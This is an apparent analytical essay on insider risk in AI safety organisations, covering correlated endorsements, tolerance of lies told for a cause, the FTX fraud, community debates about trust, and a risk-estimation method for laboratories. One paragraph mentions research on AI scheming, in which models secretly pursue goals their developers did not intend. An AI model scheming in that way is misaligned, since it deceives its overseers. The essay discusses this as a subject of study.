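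Now suppose that only the first endorser examined the applicant and the other three repeated his opinion. They would have endorsed her after he did whether she was honest or not, so their endorsements are no further evidence of her honesty. The odds stay at 1 to 297, or about 1 in 300, as they were after the first endorsement. A board that treats the four endorsements as independent believes the risk is 27 times smaller than it is.

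Someone who only passes on a friend's opinion also deprives the board of the warning that an independent refusal would give. An independent judge would refuse to endorse 10 per cent of honest applicants and 70 per cent of deceivers, so a refusal multiplies the odds of deception by seven. If the second person had examined the applicant and declined to vouch for her, the odds would have risen from 1 in 297 to about 1 in 42.

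A board that insisted on all four independent endorsements would also turn away about a third of honest applicants, since only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66 per cent, would earn them all.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that deceivers earn endorsements only 30 per cent of the time. A skilled impostor might earn them as often as an honest person does, in which case even four independent endorsements would leave the odds at 1 to 99. Real endorsements tend to fall between the two cases. Four people may have formed their own opinions of the applicant, but at the same dinners and from the same published papers, so if she hid something from one of them, she hid it from all of them.

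### The awkwardness of asking for proof

Suppose a board member thinks there is a 1 in 300 chance that his friend is deceiving him. If he asks her for proof, then 299 times out of 300 he will learn nothing and may offend her. Any strain on the friendship would fall on him, while everyone in the organisation would benefit from catching a deceiver. He may well decide to say nothing, and if the rest of the board reasons the same way, nobody will ask.

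People who challenge members of their own group do seem to suffer socially for it. Galak and Critcher (2022), in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, cite research showing that people often dislike whistleblowers in their own organisation, because the apparent disloyalty outweighs the attempt to make the group behave better. This evidence is indirect, because asking to see a document, unlike whistleblowing, doesn't involve an accusation. Researchers also often ask each other for data, so questions about money, outside contacts or loyalties are probably more awkward than questions about results.

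A request for proof offends people because it suggests that the person asking doubts them in particular. It no longer suggests this if the organisation asks everyone for the same proof. But the rule only works if senior and popular people aren't exempt. Once the board has waived the check for some of its friends, the people it still checks will reasonably wonder why they weren't exempted too.

### Devotion to the cause, and lies told for it

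The belief that a committed person wouldn't lie treats loyalty as a sign of good character in general. Galak and Critcher found something like this among American voters who read about politicians whose public statements a fact-checker had flagged as false. When a falsehood supported his party's policies, people tended to see the politician as someone his own side could trust and the other side couldn't. The more that people on his side saw him this way, the more moral they thought he was, even outside politics.

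The falsehoods could still make the politician seem less trustworthy in general, even to his own supporters. Voters also see politicians from a distance, whereas colleagues have other evidence about each other's character and may need to rely less on shared loyalties. Still, the result counts against treating devotion as a guarantee of honesty, because the sign of devotion in these experiments was a false statement.

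Members may also know about a lie and excuse it. Galak and Critcher found that Republicans and Democrats both judged their own party's falsehoods more acceptable than the other party's, even after the researchers accounted for people who thought the report was fake news or the error was unintentional. In *Politics makes bastards of us all*, Hull, Warren and Smith (2024) likewise describe people as more forgiving of wrongdoing by members of their own party.

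Allison Mueller and Linda Skitka, psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC), studied moral conviction using the responses of people who had read a political monologue about federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an American provider of contraception and abortion. People were more lenient about a lie when it supported a position they believed was morally right. According to UIC's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, Mueller thinks supporters see such lies as an acceptable and perhaps necessary means to a higher moral end. Skitka adds that people wouldn't be comfortable excusing a heinous crime for the same reason.

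In Galak and Critcher's experiments, this leniency was strongest for falsehoods that advanced the party's stated agenda. It was weaker for politicians' false stories about their own past, and for falsehoods meant to stop eligible people from voting, even though keeping opponents from voting would help the party. People seem to judge a lie by whether it fits what the group openly stands for, not only by whether it helps the group. Staff at an AI safety organisation that makes honesty a stated aim might therefore tolerate lying less, though nobody in these experiments belonged to one.

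The politicians' lies were also not meant to harm their own supporters, so the research is more relevant to lies that an AI laboratory's staff tell outsiders than to lies they tell each other. Colleagues might tolerate an exaggerated test result in a briefing to politicians if they thought it would lead to a good law. They would have much less reason to forgive a researcher who lied to them to get hold of the model weights. Tolerating lies to outsiders could still make it easier to lie to colleagues, because staff would get used to leaving false statements unchallenged.

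### How trust creates opportunities

Trust can also increase what a dishonest person can do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued this in 1985, as part of a wider claim that economic life depends on networks of personal relationships. He thought neither contracts nor a general sense of morality could explain why most people deal honestly with each other most of the time. He mostly credited ongoing relationships, but he also described three ways in which they can make wrongdoing worse.

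A person who trusts someone is more exposed to them than to a stranger. Embezzlers, for example, must first gain enough trust to be allowed to handle the accounts. Fraud is also easier for a team, and its members must trust each other, so they often have an existing relationship. The shape of a network also affects how far the damage can spread, because people with many allies can organise something larger than the scattered, small-scale harm that strangers with no ties can do each other.

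Granovetter's example was the diamond trade, where merchants have sealed valuable deals with a handshake. They can do this because their close community watches its members and quickly spreads news of any cheating. Yet the trade has had notorious thefts by insiders. In one case, a diamond company's owner submitted invoices for sales that had never happened, which required help from his accounting staff.

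The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that gives its most trusted researchers the widest access. If friendship makes a researcher half as likely to betray the laboratory but leads the laboratory to give her access to four times as much valuable material, the expected loss doubles. Collusion is a particular worry where friends approve each other's requests. A second signature adds little protection if the second person is part of the scheme or signs out of habit.

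Granovetter supported his argument with examples and didn't measure how often trust leads to wrongdoing. He thought such betrayals were rare and attributed this to the power of personal relationships and reputation. His argument therefore supports limiting what any one person can do, but gives little reason to suspect one's friends.

### Whether trusting teams check each other less

In a study published in 2004, the management researcher Claus Langfred examined self-managing student teams, which decided for themselves how to divide their work. After four months, the students filled in questionnaires about how they felt about each other. Teams did worse when they combined high trust with little monitoring and a lot of individual autonomy.

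Trust and separate work plausibly cause trouble together. People who work side by side notice each other's mistakes without trying to, but people who work separately find out only if someone looks, and members of a trusting team may see no reason to. *Too much trust could actually be bad for business, study finds*, published by WashU, where Langfred then worked, quotes his conclusion that "all teams need at least some level of monitoring".

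The study measured performance, however, and a team can perform badly without anyone lying. Students who work together for four months also know each other less well than long-standing colleagues do. *How Does Trust Affect the Performance of Ongoing Teams?* (De Jong and Elfring, 2010) studied established teams of tax consultants and found nearly the opposite. Trust was associated with better performance, partly because members of trusting teams monitored each other more and put in more effort.

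The two results may be compatible. Keeping track of a colleague's work can be a way of helping her, and people may allow more of it when they trust each other. A tax consultant who trusts her team can show them a difficult return before she files it. A colleague who checks the return for mistakes is likely to catch honest errors but may miss false figures that the consultant prepared with care. The tax study is good evidence against the claim that trust always reduces monitoring, but it doesn't show whether trusting teams are good at catching liars.

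*Trust and performance in business teams* pooled 55 studies of 3,671 teams and also found a large positive relationship between trust and performance. A broader analysis of 112 studies found an average correlation of 0.30, so differences in trust would account for about 9 per cent of the differences in performance. ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary of that analysis, reports that trust seemed to matter most in teams where a few people make most decisions, and least where people can work fairly independently. Research staff who spend weeks alone on their own experiments may therefore gain less from trust than these averages suggest, and Langfred's results imply that their work most needs checking.

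### The case for trusting people one knows

Someone who has worked with a colleague for ten years knows things about her that no background check could uncover. He has seen whether she admits mistakes that nobody would have noticed, how she treats people who can't help her, and whether her account of a meeting matches what he heard there. A criminal record check covers only what the authorities found out, and an interview shows only how she behaves for an hour when she wants a job. An impostor can prepare for both, but keeping up a false character for ten years in front of people who see her every day would be much harder.

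Granovetter gave several reasons to prefer this kind of knowledge to a general reputation. It is easy to get, detailed and known to be accurate, and people who expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to behave well. Long relationships also become social, and people then strongly expect honesty from each other. He warned that replacing trust with rules gives an organisation's members a motive to find clever ways around the rules. The Indian loan officers described earlier show that familiarity can improve decisions, since borrowers from the officers' own group repaid better.

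Too little trust can also cost people more than too much. In a later revision of *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler and colleagues used more than 100,000 responses to a survey covering mostly European countries. They compared people's incomes with how far they thought others could be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10. Income was highest for people who answered about 7. Those who answered 10 earned 7 per cent less, and those who answered 0 earned 14 per cent less, a gap about as large as the benefit of a college degree.

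A simple model shows why both mistakes cost money. An investor has savings E and hands an amount S to a partner, who turns it into f(S), with each extra pound adding less than the one before. An honest partner returns a fraction γ of the result, and a cheat keeps everything. If the true share of honest partners is π, the investor's average income is E − S + πγf(S). He doesn't know π, so he relies on his own belief about it, τ, and invests until he expects the last pound to bring back exactly one pound.

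His last pound actually brings back π/τ pounds on average, where π is the true share of honest partners and τ is the share he believes are honest. He does best when the two are equal. If 60 per cent of partners are honest and he believes that 90 per cent are, his last pound brings back only 67 pence on average. If he believes that only 40 per cent are honest, he stops too early, when another pound would have brought back about £1.50.

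The survey results fit this model but have other possible explanations. Higher earners might trust people more because life has treated them well, which could explain why income rises with trust at first but not why it falls at the highest levels of trust. Butler and colleagues also used statistical methods meant to rule this explanation out. Much of the fall came from people who answered 10, so the researchers looked separately at Sweden, where many people give high answers, and found the same pattern. They also found that more trusting people were more likely to have been cheated by banks, builders and sellers of food or second-hand goods, after allowing for the fact that being cheated makes people less trusting.

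By one set of estimates, most people would earn more if they trusted others slightly more than the average person does. In a country where the average answer is 5, the best level for income would be 6.7. A board that responds to stories of fraud by suspecting everyone would probably lose more than one that trusts too much, at least in ordinary dealings.

Access to a powerful AI model differs from an ordinary dealing, however. In the investment model, the investor can lose only what he handed over, but a laboratory that loses its AI model's weights can't get them back, and other people may suffer most of the harm. The investor also can't check his partner, so he can protect himself only by investing less. A laboratory, by contrast, can give a researcher the access she needs and check what she does with it.

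### When trust helps and when it harms

The board's trust in the researcher who wants a model without its safety filters is most useful if it comes from seeing how she behaved when she had something to lose by being honest. If a colleague saw her withdraw a result that would have made her famous, that is much stronger evidence of her honesty than a decade of worrying about AI risk. The people who vouch for her should have formed their opinions separately and felt free to refuse. If they are all repeating one friend's view, the board should count them as one endorsement.

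Trust also helps if it leads her to show people more of her unfinished work. But it makes checking worse if she works alone and everyone assumes someone else is checking her work. A team's average level of monitoring can hide this problem. De Jong and a co-author found in two further studies that the effects of trust and monitoring depended on how evenly they were spread within a team. One careful colleague may not make up for three who never check, particularly if the careful one is away when a check is needed.

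The board should also consider what would happen if its good opinion of someone were wrong. It can reasonably take a friend's word about a draft paper, because other researchers can find any errors later and the author can correct them. It has much less reason to take a friend's word before giving them the ability to copy the model weights, because discovering a theft later wouldn't undo it.

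## What FTX and later disputes show about trust in the AI safety community

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is the closest the AI safety community has come to an affinity fraud, in which someone defrauds members of a group he belongs to. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been an effective altruist for almost a decade, and his foundation supported AI safety among other causes. Other effective altruists trusted him partly because he was one of them. But most of the money he stole belonged to ordinary customers of the exchange, so the case is less like an affinity fraud than it first seems.

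### Bankman-Fried's start in effective altruism

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, introduced Bankman-Fried to the movement in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill told him about "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried became a trader, and 80,000 Hours featured him on its homepage as an example of earning to give. He then worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, before founding the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017. Alameda's first employees and funding all came from effective altruism, according to Nishad Singh, who later became head of engineering at FTX.

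In April 2018 Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda and previously run the Centre, resigned from Alameda along with colleagues. Her reasons included "concerns over risk management and business ethics", according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018*. About half of Alameda's staff left around that time. Bankman-Fried nevertheless stayed on the board of the Centre's American arm until 2019.

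The movement's leaders heard about the dispute. In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that people had warned them since 2018 that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent, and that the leaders had apparently dismissed the warnings. One person said he had threatened a colleague at Alameda by saying that MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky would believe him over the colleague. If that is accurate, he understood how useful his standing in the movement was. But TIME's sources were recalling these events after he had become notorious, and some were anonymous.

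The warnings also concerned his character, not a crime. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by someone who worked at Alameda for about three months in early 2018, points out that the people who left then did so before FTX existed. They could not have seen firsthand how it would treat its customers' money. MacAskill later wrote that many people wrongly concluded that the 2018 misgivings had been mistaken, or that Bankman-Fried had matured. His growing fortune may have helped persuade them. A person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich.

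Little of the evidence is public, so it is hard to settle who is right. The law firm Mintz carried out an investigation for Effective Ventures, a charity whose board included MacAskill. When a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024, some effective altruists were still calling for a broader review of how the movement might have helped him.

### How the fraud worked

When a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction in June, Judge Parker set out the trial evidence (*U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026). Bankman-Fried controlled both the FTX exchange and its largest customer, Alameda. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that the two of them had built "special privileges" into FTX's software, which gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. Some money that customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account.

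Alameda held mostly cryptocurrency, and its net worth fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022. Lenders asked for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who by then ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

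The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Ellison, Wang and Singh testified under cooperation agreements, so they had a reason to blame him. But before Ellison became a prosecution witness, she was secretly recorded telling Alameda's staff that using customers' money had been Bankman-Fried's decision. Parker also observed that Bankman-Fried did not meaningfully contest most of the evidence on appeal.

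He argued instead that he never meant anyone to lose money, since he believed Alameda owned enough to repay everyone. The court held that this would be no defence even if true, because deceiving people into parting with their money is fraud even if they later get it back. A person can lie for years while sincerely expecting everyone to end up better off. Some of the investments did turn out well, and the journalist Molly White points out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that FTX's stake in Anthropic substantially helped to repay customers.

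Knowledge of the fraud stayed within a small group of friends. Wang had known Bankman-Fried for 15 years and had been his university roommate. Ellison had held a post in her university's effective altruism group. MacAskill wrote that he had heard misgivings about Bankman-Fried but none about Wang, Ellison or Singh, and that people had always described Singh as kind, thoughtful and honest. Singh told the jury he had wanted to resign because he knew he was taking part in something "heinously criminal", yet he helped conceal where political donations came from. This fits Granovetter's point that fraud is easier for a team whose members already trust each other.

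People outside that circle knew only part of what was happening. FTX's lawyers drafted the paperwork for loans from Alameda to Bankman-Fried and other executives, but he conceded that he never told them the money came from customers. Some of FTX's own employees kept much of their savings on the exchange, which they probably would not have done if they had known.

Bankman-Fried clearly fits one of the four kinds of deceiver described earlier, the leader who misleads the public, but it is less clear whether he did it for the cause. His mother described him as a "take-no-prisoners utilitarian", someone who judges actions strictly by their consequences. But he spent customers' money on property and a lavish life, and after the collapse he told a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Ellison's testimony suggests that people can also change on the job. She said that working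 under him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal".

### Whether it was affinity fraud

FTX mostly doesn't qualify as affinity fraud, because its victims were mainly outsiders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years* puts the losses at more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for lenders to Alameda. FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to AP (2026), and the fraud affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*. Probably few of them chose it because they shared its founder's views on charity. They wanted to trade cryptocurrency, and FTX was easy to use and let them borrow heavily.

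Professional investors trusted Bankman-Fried too. FTX raised about $2 billion, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and $100 million each from SoftBank and a Canadian teachers' pension fund. These firms had no friendships or shared beliefs to protect, so the deception can't have required affinity. Madoff's later clients were in much the same position, since they had never belonged to his community.

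Effective altruism gave Bankman-Fried the staff and money to start Alameda, as well as a reputation. Sequoia published a profile that presented his ethics as FTX's advantage over its competitors. Its writer said he would rather trust Bankman-Fried with his money than someone who shared his own libertarian views. Outsiders apparently took membership of a group devoted to doing good as evidence of honesty, just as insiders did. One flattering profile doesn't show how many investors were persuaded this way, and most were presumably more interested in the profits.

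The movement itself lost mainly money that Bankman-Fried had promised it. He launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, with MacAskill among its advisers, and it soon became probably the largest funder of effective altruist work after Open Philanthropy. It gave out more than $160 million across all its causes in under nine months, and only part of that went to AI safety work. After the bankruptcy, organisations learned that the fund would not pay grants it had already committed, and they didn't know whether they would have to return money they had already spent.

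FTX was therefore a fraud on the public that grew out of a close-knit group. The group provided accomplices and credibility, but most of the victims were outside it. A leader of an AI laboratory could similarly lie about a model's safety, and most of the people at risk would be outside the community that had vouched for him.

### Red flags and base rates

After the collapse, Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing effective altruist, disputed the view of many people outside the movement that the fraud should have been obvious. He argued that the warning signs they cited, such as FTX's large reported profits, Bahamas base, young founders and involvement in cryptocurrency, were reasons for scrutiny but only weak evidence of fraud.

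Such signs might be weak evidence of fraud, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5 out of 100 cryptocurrency exchanges are frauds, and that all 5 have young founders and an offshore base. If 76 of the 95 honest exchanges also have both, then 81 exchanges show the warning signs and only 5 of those are frauds. Seeing the signs therefore raises the chance that an exchange is a fraud from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

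Kaufman didn't think this excused the movement. Some effective altruists had asked how they could have caught something that Sequoia missed, and he replied that they had far more to lose. A venture capital firm expects many investments to fail and a few successes to make up for them. The movement was relying on FTX for a large share of its future income and had tied its reputation to Bankman-Fried's. It could have hired outside experts to examine him. Kaufman suspected that nobody did because effective altruism is a loose collection of people and organisations, and it wasn't clear whose job it was.

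One reply was that having more to lose doesn't make a fraud easier to see. That is true, but it does justify spending more to look for one and preparing more carefully for a collapse that nobody can predict. The movement also had information that most investors lacked. Some members had known Bankman-Fried for years, and some knew why half of Alameda's staff had left. Kaufman himself was unsure whether more vetting would have prevented the fraud.

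About a year and a half after the collapse, MacAskill said the movement should assume that its members are about average in ways unrelated to effective altruism, including how likely they are to commit crimes. He thought he had been too quick to treat someone who seemed to be on the same team as honest. He wrote that fraud is surprisingly common, especially in poorly regulated industries, and that people who commit white-collar crimes often had good reputations beforehand. In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus had put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3 per cent.

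MacAskill's most useful lesson is about governance. He thought that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a little, but that knowing FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer would have helped much more. Bankman-Fried told the jury that not having a risk management team was by far his biggest mistake. In the invented example, suppose that 4 of the 5 fraudulent exchanges and 19 of the 95 honest ones have no proper board. An exchange without one would then have a 4 in 23 chance of being a fraud, or about 17 per cent. It would still probably be honest, but if it belonged to a major donor, the beneficiaries would have good reason to pay for an audit.

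A donor can forge a balance sheet, as Alameda did for its lender, but it is harder to invent a finance chief whom visitors can meet or independent directors they can phone. Asking who could stop a leader from misusing money also doesn't require judging the leader's character, so a grantee could ask a friend this without accusing him of anything.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was more pessimistic than MacAskill. In *My updates after FTX*, he wrote that he should take more seriously the idea that effective altruism attracts some dangerous people, who are capable and ambitious but also reckless, deceptive or willing to break norms. If he is right, it would be too generous to assume that members are as trustworthy as the average person.

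The FTX case is too little evidence to decide between them. Suppose effective altruists had founded 100 substantial companies and one had been a fraud. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, so the rate could be far below that of other companies or well above it. Nobody seems to have counted how many such companies there actually are. A single case can refute the claim that devotion to the cause guarantees honesty, and it can show how large the damage might be, but it is very weak evidence of how common deceivers are.

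### Whether to keep the community high-trust

A few months later, effective altruists were arguing about whether to change how they treated each other. *Keep EA high-trust* opposed calls for much more transparency and more elaborate governance. It argued that low trust makes it harder to share resources or delegate decisions, burdens people with approvals and paperwork, and makes work demoralising. It also argued that people in the movement's organisations deserved trust, because months of hostile questions about their conduct had turned up bad decisions, lapses of judgement and honest disagreements, but little bad faith.

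The post accepted some checking, under the motto "trust but verify", as long as people weren't treated as suspects for being checked. In a reply to a critic, the author accepted the chance of another FTX, arguing that being high-trust means sometimes getting "suckered", and that this might be worth it if it doesn't happen too often. The author added that people tend to overestimate the risk of a disaster just after one has happened.

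Duncan Sabien took a similar view. He expects one or two bad things to happen when thousands of people are pursuing different aims, and he allows for them in his general opinion of the group. He thought it was bad luck that this one had happened in such an influential place.

The critic had pointed out that the culprits were insiders in the effective altruism movement. Bankman-Fried had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, spoken at the movement's main conferences and set up one of its largest funds. The people central to the fraud were more involved in the movement than most of its members, so checking newcomers while trusting insiders would have missed them. Another commenter doubted that the questions asked since FTX had cleared anyone, because organisations had avoided answering many of them on legal grounds.

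A former hedge fund manager compared high trust to selling options, which earns a small, steady income in good times and occasionally causes a loss that ruins the seller. If checks cost $500,000 a year and would prevent a $100 million loss, they pay for themselves when the chance of that loss is above 1 in 200 a year. *Keep EA high-trust* argued that the chance was low and the burden of checking, including the damage to morale, was high. Its critics were more worried about the size of the loss. Neither side had good figures for any of these.

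Other people wanted to keep trust but give it a better basis. One recalled leaving his wallet on his desk as a graduate student, in a building where nobody seemed to steal. When something did go missing, he learned that the building had always had security cameras, which made stealing difficult and let staff relax. He thought effective altruism had copied the relaxed atmosphere without the safeguards. He also thought that trusting someone not to take a wallet was no reason to let them run a large business with almost no oversight.

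*Correctly Calibrated Trust* warned against assuming that someone is fine because they have funding, status, podcast appearances or popular forum posts. Each of these may show only that somebody else was impressed, as with the repeated endorsements in the earlier example.

Several proposals dealt with donors. Some people wanted an outside auditor to review the finances of anyone who offered a very large gift. Others suggested that donors move the money into a separate foundation before anyone relied on it. One commenter noted that the main foundation behind Open Philanthropy already files tax returns that show how much its donors have irrevocably given away. Another commenter would accept almost anyone's money but give them no status in return. Donors might resent an investigation and take their money elsewhere, though this would probably happen less often if every large donor were investigated.

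These proposals are compatible with most of what *Keep EA high-trust* defends, because they put checks on people who control large sums and leave everyday cooperation alone.

### The 2025 argument about integrity

In November 2025, members of the AI safety community argued online about whether it was unusually honest. One wrote that he hoped the community would hold itself to high standards of integrity and honour. Another replied that it had no particular claim to either. The second thought people were more likely to meet someone actively trying to mislead them in the AI safety community than in a typical university department, start-up, religion or political party. Of the groups he considered, he was warier only of AI companies and the US military.

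He did not think AI safety researchers were worse people. He thought they were unusually capable and determined, held intense shared beliefs, and in many cases judged actions too simply by their expected results. When such people decide to influence what others believe, he thought, they plan it carefully and do it well, while politicians say false things more casually and put less effort into being believed.

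A participant with ten years in the community said he had never seen this kind of planning. His own organisation, which explains AI risk to policymakers, tests its messages extensively on volunteers, but it has strict rules about saying only what it believes and admitting doubts. The critic answered that many people test their messages but don't follow such rules, and cited FTX and one other organisation. The first participant objected that two extreme cases couldn't show that such conduct was routine, and the critic agreed that he hadn't shown his examples were representative.

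That concession matters because both men were relying on personal experience. Someone with strict standards may avoid dishonest colleagues without noticing, and someone who looks for deception may remember it better. They also disagreed about who belongs to the community. The critic estimated that about half of its members work at AI companies, and he suspected that people who speak well of it are leaving those members out. The exchange is a reason to take seriously the possibility that AI safety researchers lie, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

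A third participant thought the critic was underestimating self-deception. People can convince others more easily once they have convinced themselves, and someone who notices that a claim is useful for the cause may gradually stop questioning it. People may also forget how many of their beliefs rest on deference to others. The critic agreed that self-deception happens often, but thought it was at least as common elsewhere and that deliberate planning set the community apart.

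People who deceive themselves don't mislead anyone on purpose, but they could leave a board as badly misinformed as deliberate deceivers could. Interviews and references would probably miss the problem, since a researcher who has convinced herself that a weak result is sound will defend it sincerely. An independent attempt to reproduce the result would catch the mistake whether or not she was sincere.

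The critic also described how false impressions can arise with very little lying. He thought that when FTX was giving out money, people started projects on doubtful premises because they expected the funders to like them, and he believed the same thing was still happening around Open Philanthropy. He gave no figures. In such a system, the funder ends up with a flattering picture of the work even if nobody tells an outright lie.

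### Criticism of the field's insularity

Transformer's reporting on the field's insularity makes the self-deception argument more plausible, although the reporting isn't about dishonesty. Researchers who share funders, offices and friends may mistake agreement among themselves for evidence that they are right. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in traditional venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

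The article gives two examples of what can go wrong, both from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream academic work and so reinvent existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for the subject "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a few influential people steered much of the field without any deception. But Hendrycks has his own views about what the field should fund, and the subject may also be popular because it is promising.

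The other example concerns research on scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A team of researchers compared this work to studies of ape language from about 50 years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. The team noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. It wanted better evidence because it took the risk seriously. Its argument shows why people who study scheming might be biased, but each result still has to be judged by its own experiments.

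Review by outside academics would be the natural remedy, since they have fewer friends in the community to disappoint, but they may not do it well. Transformer also reports that reviewing in computer science is hard, unpaid and compulsory, and that overworked academics increasingly have ChatGPT do it.

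## Estimating the risk in one laboratory

The risk in a particular laboratory depends mostly on what an insider could steal or falsify, and on how many people are in a position to do it. A board can learn little about this from arguments about how honest AI safety researchers are in general. It can make a first estimate in an afternoon by listing the laboratory's assets, counting the people who can reach each one and writing down why any of them might betray the laboratory. It then guesses how often people in that position do so, and how much the laboratory would lose. The counting is fairly easy and is useful even by itself. The rate of betrayal is much harder to estimate, because few thefts from AI companies have become public, and the known cases could be a large or a tiny share of the total.

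### Counting assets, people and motives

The assets most at risk are model weights, research insights, money, and the reliability of the laboratory's public claims. Suppose a laboratory has 400 staff. Perhaps 300 of them can copy the weights of its newest model, because everyone who once needed access still has it. Nearly all the staff know something about the laboratory's training methods that a competitor would like to learn. Five can approve payments, and a dozen could alter the result of a safety test before anyone outside their team saw it.

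These counts should cover everyone who could access an asset, including people who aren't supposed to. A contractor who maintains the servers may be able to read files that he has no reason to open. The counts should also include partners who hold a copy of the model, and their staff.

People with different motives target different assets. Research insights are most valuable to someone about to join or found a competitor. A foreign government is more likely to want the weights. Someone who believes in the cause is more likely to embellish a test result than to steal money. A board that writes these motives down is less likely to plan only for the betrayers it finds easiest to imagine. In a close-knit organisation, those will rarely include people who believe in the cause.

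### From a rate to a yearly chance

As an illustration, if each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of betraying the laboratory in a given year, each has a 0.999 chance of not doing so. If people decide independently, the chance that none of 300 people betrays it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74, so the chance of at least one betrayal that year is about 26 per cent. For 30 people, it is about 3 per cent. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n people who each have a yearly chance p of betraying the laboratory.

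The 0.1 per cent is invented, so the board should also try rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

| Yearly chance per person | 30 people with access | 300 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |

If a laboratory of 300 people assumes that each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of betraying it in a given year, when the true figure is 1 per cent, it will think a betrayal that year is fairly unlikely when it is almost certain. The risk also builds up over time. At 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one betrayal within five years is about 14 per cent with 30 people and 78 per cent with 300.

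These figures change little if the risk is concentrated in a few people. If 297 of the 300 staff would never betray the laboratory and the other three each have a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the average is still 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one betrayal is 27 per cent. But how the risk is distributed matters a great deal for screening, because a check that found those three people would remove the entire risk.

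The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose the 300 people belong to groups of three close friends who would only ever act together, and each person's chance is still 0.1 per cent. The laboratory then has 100 groups that might betray it, rather than 300 individuals, so the yearly chance of a betrayal falls to about 10 per cent. But every betrayal would involve three people, who could approve each other's requests. A close-knit laboratory may therefore have fewer but worse incidents than the simple formula predicts.

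### The recording device at OpenAI

The most recent case shows how easily a board could leave someone out of the count. Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, and the company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. No court has tried the case, and the allegations about his conduct remain unproven.

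Most of the published evidence comes from cameras and computer logs. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. About six weeks before the device appeared, he had allegedly asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools where meetings with outside partners usually took place. The room had no camera until after the discovery. On 5 October, a new camera there allegedly filmed him checking behind the television.

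A board estimating the risk would have needed to count everyone who could walk up to the door on a quiet afternoon. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, so a list of people with permission to use it would have been short and would have left out Alfozan.

*The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that no model weights, source code or customer data were taken. That is reassuring about the company's files, but it leaves open whether the recorder picked up research insights.

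The later court filings are mostly about whether Alfozan would flee. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held until trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, prosecutors claimed that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his release.

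Five weeks later Tse changed course and allowed him to leave jail on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Three long-standing friends guaranteed half of the bond, a costlier way to vouch for someone than a job reference. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors objected that the defence had no support for assuming the investigation was over.

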